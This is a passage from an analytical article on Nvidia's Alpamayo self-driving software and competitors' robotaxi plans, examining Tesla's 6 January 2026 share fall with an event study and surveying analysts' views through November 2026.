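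That schedule is very ambitious. If the first two cities open at the end of June 2027, Uber and Nvidia would have 18 months to add 26 more by the end of 2028, or about three every two months. Tesla added six areas in roughly 13 months after opening in Austin, and in one of them an employee still sits at the wheel. Uber and Nvidia would have to expand about three times as fast, on four continents with different rules. Starting in two cities in 2027 is much more plausible than reaching 28 by the end of 2028.

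In January, Soares described the Mercedes-Benz S-Class, one of the vehicles intended for Uber, as having backup computers, cameras, radar and lidar. That makes it much more suitable for driverless rides than the CLA, but Soares called it "L4-ready" and gave no launch date for the service. In October, Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia extended their partnership to the next generation of assisted and automated driving systems, as Vimal (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz expands automated driving alliance with Nvidia*.

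After expressing interest, Lucid found a customer for its cars in September, when it agreed with Bolt, a European ride-hailing company, to deploy at least 25,000 autonomous vehicles. A month later, Bolt chose Nvidia to provide the driving software, according to *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026). This version of the software, which Nvidia calls the Alpamayo Stack, combines a reasoning model with classical perception and planning.

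The first cars are due in Madrid in 2027. Initially they will collect data to develop and test the software rather than carry passengers, and even that needs regulatory approval. The original agreement relied on Lucid's planned midsize platform (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe*). The platform's first model, the Cosmos, had already been delayed to 2027, and a disguised prototype was seen on a Californian motorway in October (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's $50,000 Cosmos spotted testing in California after 2027 delay*). The plan for 25,000 vehicles is therefore serious, but it doesn't threaten Tesla's robotaxis in the next year.

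In October 2025, Stellantis, whose brands include Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, set a target of starting production of robotaxis with Nvidia's software in 2028. Nvidia's *Redefining Auto Innovation With AI and Digitalization* lists Stellantis among the companies that have adopted DRIVE AV for Level 4. Even if Stellantis meets its target, it will reach the market well after Tesla and Waymo.

Volvo Cars shows how long such plans can take. In October 2026, more than seven years after choosing Nvidia's platform, it announced another agreement with Nvidia for future cars that can handle motorways, cities and parking. Volvo wants to gradually introduce "eyes-off" and later "mind-off" driving, according to Evertiq's *Volvo Cars expands Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (2026).

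Many other projects are still at an early stage. Vimal (2026) reported in *Kakao Mobility and Nvidia partner on L4 autonomous driving* that Kakao Mobility, a South Korean ride-hailing company, signed a memorandum with Nvidia in November on Level 4 technology for Kia vans. A memorandum usually records an intention to work together without committing anyone to produce a vehicle. Potter wrote in October that none of Nvidia's European projects, which also include Volkswagen vans and Einride's freight trucks, was yet a full commercial service on public roads.

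These plans make Musk's estimate look too late for supervised driving. Mercedes-Benz plans to sell its system across the United States from spring 2027, and Hyundai should follow in the second half of 2028. Even if Hyundai is a year late, a very large carmaker would be competing with FSD by the end of 2029, less than four years after Musk's post. Musk's estimate of five or six years is still plausible for private cars that drive themselves. Nvidia hopes to reach that market in 2028, but none of the plans in the table gives a launch date for such a car.

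### Waymo and the Chinese companies

Tesla already has strong competition from companies that don't use Nvidia's driving software. Waymo is the main rival to its robotaxis, and passengers in Austin can choose between the two. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over 50 million miles. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, according to a summary published alongside CBT News' *Tesla CEO Musk shrugs off Nvidia’s autonomous push unveiled at CES*. Tesla has published nothing comparable for its unsupervised cars. Waymo doesn't sell cars to private buyers, though, so it threatens Tesla's robotaxi plans much more than its FSD sales.

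Uber, Lucid and the software company Nuro planned to expand their robotaxi service from San Francisco to Houston, where Tesla also operates, according to InsideEVs' *After San Francisco, The Lucid Gravity Robotaxi Eyes Its Next Big Market*. Nuro writes the driving software for those cars but uses Nvidia's in-car computers. Nvidia's hardware could therefore help a competitor put pressure on Tesla before Nvidia's driving software does.

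In China, the pressure had started before Musk's forecast. Mercedes-Benz was already selling its Momenta-based system there, which contradicts the idea that an older carmaker would need many years to offer something like FSD, at least for supervised driving. Lee reported in December that BYD and XPeng also collect large amounts of data from driver-assistance systems that customers already use.

Opinions of Chinese carmakers have changed quickly. In January 2025, analysts at the investment bank Piper Sandler called them "laggards" in using camera data to train AI, according to Fortune. By October 2026, even Musk accepted that Tesla did not yet have a real lead over them in China.

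From the 2027 model year, the United States bans the sale of new cars with driving software from companies linked to China. Chinese suppliers are therefore a more immediate problem for Tesla in China and other countries that allow their software than in the United States.

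## How did share prices and analysts react?

Tesla's shares fell 4.1% on Tuesday 6 January 2026, the first trading day after Jensen Huang's keynote at CES. Many market reports blamed Nvidia. For example, *Tesla stock drops 3.7% as Nvidia unveils AI to accelerate autonomy rollout* (Kharkov, 2026) says that investors feared Tesla was losing its first-mover advantage. Nvidia probably contributed, but Tesla had other bad news that week, and its shares move this much every few weeks.

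### Prices from 2 to 9 January

The table compares Tesla with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| Date | Tesla | Change | S&P 500 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | $438.07 | −2.6% | 6,858 | +0.2% |
| 5 January | $451.67 | +3.1% | 6,902 | +0.6% |
| 6 January | $432.96 | −4.1% | 6,945 | +0.6% |
| 7 January | $431.41 | −0.4% | 6,922 | −0.3% |
| 8 January | $435.80 | +1.0% | 6,921 | 0.0% |
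| 9 January | About $443 | +1.7% | 6,966 | +0.6% |

The first two Tesla closes come from ConvexTrade's *Tesla (TSLA) in 2026* (2026) and the third from MEXC's *Tesla (TSLA) Stock Falls 4% After Nvidia Announces Autonomous Driving AI Platform* (2026). The price for 7 January is the lowest close of the year up to 14 January in Macrotrends' *Tesla* (2026). For 8 January, the table uses the price of a share award to a Tesla executive, listed in Discounting Cash Flows' *Tesla, Inc. Insider Trading* (2026). The last price was recorded during trading, when Invezz's *Tesla stock surges nearly 2% today* (2026) reported a rise of 1.74%.

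Huang spoke late on Monday and Elon Musk replied that evening, so investors had a night to think about both before the market opened. Asianet Newsable reported that Tesla shares were down only 0.2% in premarket trading, although small investors on the site Stocktwits were already "extremely bearish". During the regular session, the price ranged from $428.78 to $448.25, according to a copy of Investing.com's Tesla page. At least four-fifths of the day's fall therefore came after the market opened.

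This delay is weak evidence against Nvidia as the cause. Few people trade before the market opens, and large funds often wait for regular hours, when they can sell many shares without pushing the price down as far. Investors may also have needed some hours to decide what a free driving model meant for Tesla.

Other parts of the keynote had a much clearer effect on share prices. Shares in storage companies rose after Huang described new processors with an extra layer of storage. Newsday (2026) reported gains of 27.6% for Sandisk and 16.8% for Western Digital. Shares in two makers of cooling equipment fell after Huang described how efficient the new chips were, according to The Standard's *Chip stocks jump on AI optimism Dow ends at record high* (2026), a Reuters report that doesn't mention Tesla.

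Nvidia's own shares fell 0.5% that day. Investors gave no sign of expecting much new income from driving software, which is unsurprising because Nvidia earned about 1% of its revenue from cars.

Uber's shares rose 5.95% to $85.54. Sherwood News' *Uber jumps after unveiling Lucid robotaxi at CES* linked the rise to the robotaxi that Uber had presented with Lucid and Nuro on the same Monday. That car doesn't use Nvidia's driving software, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of Alpamayo, or whether they expected Nvidia to help companies other than Tesla run robotaxis.

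Mobileye's share price can't show how investors judged Nvidia's software, because Mobileye announced that week that it was buying a robot company for $900 million. Mobileye would otherwise have been a better test than Uber, since it sells driver-assistance technology to carmakers and competes directly with Nvidia. Its shares rose more than 10% after trading closed on 6 January, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mobileye Global Shares Rally On $900M Mentee Robotics Deal* (2026). They finished the next day only 0.49% higher, at $12.24, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Jan. 7* (2026).

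### How much of the fall did Nvidia cause?

Economists use an event study to estimate how much of a price change the general market does not explain. The formula is:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly a share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market does not move. Kharkov gave Tesla's β as 1.8, which means that Tesla typically rises 1.8% when the market rises 1%. For a single day α is tiny, so the calculation can treat it as zero. The S&P 500 rose 0.62% on 6 January, which gives:

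−4.14% − (0 + 1.8 × 0.62%) = −4.14% − 1.12% = −5.26%

Tesla's shares did about 5.3% worse than their usual relationship with the market would predict. The exact β, which measures the stock's sensitivity to market moves, makes little difference, since the 1.74 that Google Finance's *Tesla Inc* (2026) gave in November puts the shortfall at 5.2%.

However, Tesla's shares are very volatile. yennj12's *Tesla Inc. (TSLA) — Price History* (2026) puts their annualized volatility at 46.72% over the year to August 2026. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily swing of 2.9%. The abnormal return was 1.8 times that.

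A stricter comparison would also remove the market's movements from Tesla's daily swing. If the S&P 500 typically moves 0.8% a day, the remaining swing is √(2.94² − (1.8 × 0.8)²), or about 2.6%, and the abnormal return was about twice that. Researchers often require a ratio of about two before they treat a result as more than chance, so this fall is borderline.

Tesla's later prices also show that the fall was not exceptional. Stock Alarm (2026) lists Tesla's daily closes from 17 February to 15 May. Over those 62 daily changes, the stock fell by more than 4.1% twice and rose by more than 4.1% twice, an average of about one move of that size every three weeks.

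The result also depends on the dates used. Tesla rose 3.1% on Monday, before Huang spoke, with an abnormal return of about +2%, so some of Tuesday's fall may have reversed that rise. Over the two days combined, the abnormal return was −3.3%.

An event study also can't separate the effect of Nvidia's entry from that of other news about Tesla. On 2 January, Tesla had announced that it delivered 418,227 cars in the fourth quarter of 2025, down 16% from a year earlier. Morningstar's *Tesla* (2026) attributed part of the decline to the end in September of an American tax credit for electric cars. Tesla delivered 1.64 million cars in 2025 and lost first place in electric car sales to the Chinese company BYD, which sold almost 2.26 million, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Loses EV Crown to BYD After Second Annual Sales Drop* (2026).

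Tesla's delivery figures are a poor explanation for a fall in its shares on Tuesday 6 January. The shares dropped 2.6% when Tesla published the figures on 2 January, and *Stock Market Today, Jan. 2* (2026) linked that drop to the deliveries. By Monday's close, the shares were slightly above their price before the announcement. Investors could have reconsidered the figures on Tuesday, but they had learned nothing new about total deliveries.

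On Tuesday, Germany's road traffic agency said Tesla's sales there had nearly halved in December, and British figures showed a 29% fall, RTÉ reported. Invezz's *Tesla stock down 3% today* (2026) treated these declines as a second cause of the stock's fall, alongside Nvidia, and noted that Germany's electric car market had grown 43.2% in 2025 while Tesla's sales there shrank.

But Germany accounted for only 19,390 of Tesla's sales in 2025, or 1.2% of its worldwide deliveries. Tesla's fourth-quarter total already included its December deliveries in Europe, so the new figures showed where demand was weak, not that Tesla had sold even fewer cars than investors thought. The figures were also out before the market opened, when Inshorts' *Tesla sales in Germany nearly halve in 2025, data shows* (2026) put Tesla's shares down by about 0.5%. If the calm early trading is evidence against Nvidia as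 the cause, it is also evidence against European sales.

PWS (2026) instead attributed Tesla's fall to Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker owned by Hyundai, which had shown humanoid robots at CES that compete with Tesla's Optimus. This explanation is plausible because investors were also counting on Optimus for future profits, and the news was about as recent as Nvidia's.

Nvidia's announcement was probably the most important of these causes, because it was new and concerned the business that many investors expected to provide most of Tesla's future profits. But one day's price change isn't enough to determine how much of the fall it caused.

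### What was the fall worth?

Tesla's share price fell by $18.71 on 6 January. Google listed Tesla as having 3.75 billion shares, so Tesla's market value fell by about $70 billion. If the shares had risen with the market as usual, they would have been worth about $89 billion more.

Even $70 billion is about 30 times Nvidia's automotive revenue for the fiscal year that ended that month. The gap is so large because a share price reflects the profits investors expect over decades, so a small change in those expectations can move a company's market value by far more than a competitor's current sales.

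In December, the investment bank Morgan Stanley had valued Tesla at $425 a share, of which $145 came from software and network services, including FSD, and only $55 from making cars, according to Parameter. If Nvidia caused the entire fall in Tesla's share price, and investors took all of it from the $145, they cut the value of that business by 13%. That would be like lowering Tesla's expected share of a future market from 30% to 26%, which is noticeable but much less than if investors had concluded that Nvidia had beaten Tesla.

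### Investors who saw Tesla's lead shrinking

Gary Black, managing partner of the investment firm The Future Fund, argued that Nvidia "democratizes autonomy" by selling carmakers a complete system. He had long said that driverless cars would not be a winner-take-all market for Tesla, and he saw the announcement as support for that view, according to Benzinga's *UBER Stock Surges 6% After Nvidia's Alpamayo Reveal* (7 January 2026).

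Black said Uber would benefit most. Investors had worried that Tesla and Waymo would keep their driverless cars on their own ride-hailing services and leave Uber with none. Most carmakers that buy Nvidia's system have no such service, so they would need Uber to find passengers. Black estimated that removing the driver could eventually halve the cost of a ride.

The argument about Uber is sound, but Black had weaker evidence for his view that Tesla's lead was, in Benzinga's summary, "rapidly eroding". He relied on the Mercedes-Benz launch that Huang had promised for the first quarter, which would not have given Uber a driverless car even if it had happened on time.

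Freda Duan, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter Capital, said the same day that Nvidia was for the first time offering the system that makes the driving decisions, and that this could become an "Android moment" if it worked. In that case, Tesla's eventual market share would probably be smaller, according to Asianet Newsable's *Is Tesla’s Autonomy Premium At Risk?* (2026).

Duan also thought that uncertainty alone could lower Tesla's share price, because investors might apply a higher discount rate, the yearly rate they use to convert future profits into today's money. At 9%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth $42 today. At 11%, it is worth $35, or 17% less, even though the expected profit is the same. Tesla is especially sensitive to the discount rate because so much of its value depends on future profits.

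Duan estimated that Tesla had spent $3 billion to $4 billion on training its driving system in 2024 and would need to spend about $5 billion a year to stay ahead. Duan acknowledged that many cars on the road have only one or two cameras, which is an obstacle for carmakers that turn to Nvidia, but said that this would change and that Chinese carmakers did not have the problem.

NDTV's *NVIDIA Unveils 'Alpamayo', World's 1st Reasoning AI For Autonomous Cars* (2026) quotes Dan Ives, then an analyst at Wedbush Securities, as calling the announcement "a shot across the bow" that showed Nvidia would be a major company in autonomous driving. Yet Wedbush kept its $600 price target for Tesla, among the highest of any firm, because it saw long-term potential in robotaxis and robots. The two opinions are compatible if the market grows enough for both companies.

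Nvidia's press release quoted Owen Chen, an analyst at S&P Global. Nvidia chose the quotation, so it is better read as an endorsement than as an independent assessment. S&P Global's own article is more useful because it also considers what carmakers could lose by depending on Nvidia.

### Analysts who saw no immediate threat

Morgan Stanley analyst Andrew Percoco gave the firmest defence of Tesla's lead. In a note circulating by 12 January, according to Blockchain News (2026), he wrote of Tesla and its competitors: "It's not even close". Teslarati's *Tesla analyst teases self-driving dominance in new note* reported that his main reason was the amount of driving data Tesla collects from its customers' cars.

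Percoco's second reason was that carmakers still have work to do after choosing Nvidia. They have to find room for the computer and sensors, synchronise them, prove that the system is safe and reduce its cost. The Gentle Light's *Tesla's autonomy lead seen as years ahead, Morgan Stanley says* reported that Percoco expected this to take years, though Nvidia's system could still save carmakers some of the expense. Delays to the Mercedes-Benz system have since supported this part of his argument.

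However, Percoco rated Tesla "equal-weight", which is not a recommendation to buy. It means Percoco expected the shares to do about as well as others in the same group. The $425 target was also below the share price at the time. Percoco apparently believed that Tesla was far ahead and that its share price already reflected this.

Other analysts had been negative about Tesla for reasons unrelated to Nvidia. On 2 January, Morningstar called the shares moderately overvalued and predicted that deliveries would keep falling through the first three quarters of 2026. HSBC recommended reducing holdings and set a price target of $131, according to Particle's *Tesla Stock Falls After Nvidia Unveils Open-Source Self-Driving AI*.

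Wedbush's target for Tesla was more than four times HSBC's. Their analysts had the same sales figures but differed by $469 a share on what the company was worth, far more than the $19 the shares fell. They disagreed mostly about whether robotaxis and robots would ever earn large profits, and Nvidia was only one of the factors that could affect those profits.

### Did the worry last?

Tesla's shares recovered most of their 6 January loss within a week. Macrotrends' average for the year to 14 January implies an average close of about $447 on 9, 12 and 13 January, which is a recovery of three-quarters. Invezz attributed the rise on 9 January to optimism about the Cybercab and faster progress on FSD. The recovery makes a lasting shock less likely, although good news about Tesla could have outweighed continuing worry about Nvidia.

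The shares then fell again, to $423.64 on 20 January, their lowest price since December, according to Trading Economics' *Tesla Stock Price Hits 7-week Low* (2026). They ended the month at $430.41, close to their price after Nvidia's announcement.

After Tesla's earnings call in late January, Morgan Stanley was more concerned about Tesla's spending than about Nvidia. Tesla was ending production of the Model S and Model X and investing heavily in robots and autonomous driving. In *Exit Model X/S, Enter Robots*, its analysts Percoco and Haigian lowered their price target for Tesla from $425 to $415 and expected the company to use up $8 billion of cash in 2026. They considered the investment necessary to "cement" Tesla's leadership in autonomous vehicles, so they still assumed it was leading.

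According to Barchart (2026), Colin Langan of the bank Wells Fargo said in February that Tesla's January deliveries in four major markets were 18% lower than a year earlier, and warned against buying the shares just because they had become cheaper. Langan thought Tesla's robots and other AI projects were years from making a profit.

Tesla's price swung widely for the rest of the year. It closed as low as $343.25 on 8 April, was back at $445.27 on 13 May, and lost 26% in July. On 20 November it fell 7.6% to $345.82, which was 23% below its last close before Nvidia's announcement affected trading. Anyone who sold Tesla in January because of Alpamayo and stayed out would have avoided that loss, but this doesn't show that Alpamayo was a good reason to sell.

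The analysts who lowered their opinions of Tesla mostly blamed its sales, its spending and the slow arrival of its new businesses. In April, Morgan Stanley valued the car business at only $45 a share. The Miami Herald reported that the bank valued Tesla as a whole at $826 a share if everything worked and $131, the same as HSBC's January target, if the newer businesses failed. Musk sounded unusually cautious on a later earnings call, apparently the one in July. The Information reported that he gave no date for unsupervised driving in Europe because he did not know what regulators would decide.

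Analysts as a group had not become more negative by November. The Gentle Light's report in January counted 13 recommendations to buy Tesla, 9 to hold and 7 to sell, with an average target of $405.94. On 20 November, Google Finance counted 14 to buy, 12 to hold and 2 to sell, with an average target of $407.47. The two counts may cover different firms, and some ratings changed when a new analyst took over. Still, the average target hardly moved, and it should have fallen if analysts widely believed that Nvidia had ruined Tesla's prospects.

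Individual firms did change their minds. HSBC and Ives had started from opposite extremes but ended up much closer together. HSBC raised its rating to "hold" on the day the shares fell 7.6%, with a target of $359, nearly three times its January figure. Ives, who had moved to Yorkville Ives & Co, set a target of $500, which was $100 less than Wedbush's in January. Percoco's November target of $410 was only $15 lower than his January one.

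In the spring, analysts at Bank of America thought Uber's expanded partnership with Nvidia could bring it robotaxis from several carmakers, and they kept their target of $103 for Uber's shares, according to Stocktwits' *Uber's Nvidia Partnership For Autonomous Vehicles Quells Wall Street's Concerns*. The target was more than 32% above the market price, which means Uber was trading at no more than $78. Uber had closed at about $81 the day before its January jump, so the shares had lost the whole gain even though Nvidia's plans for Uber had become more definite.

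In January, Duan said the first meaningful evidence would come from Mercedes-Benz CLAs on the road in 2026, and that most conclusions before then would be educated guesses. In early December, investors were still waiting for that evidence, with the wider American launch now due in spring 2027.
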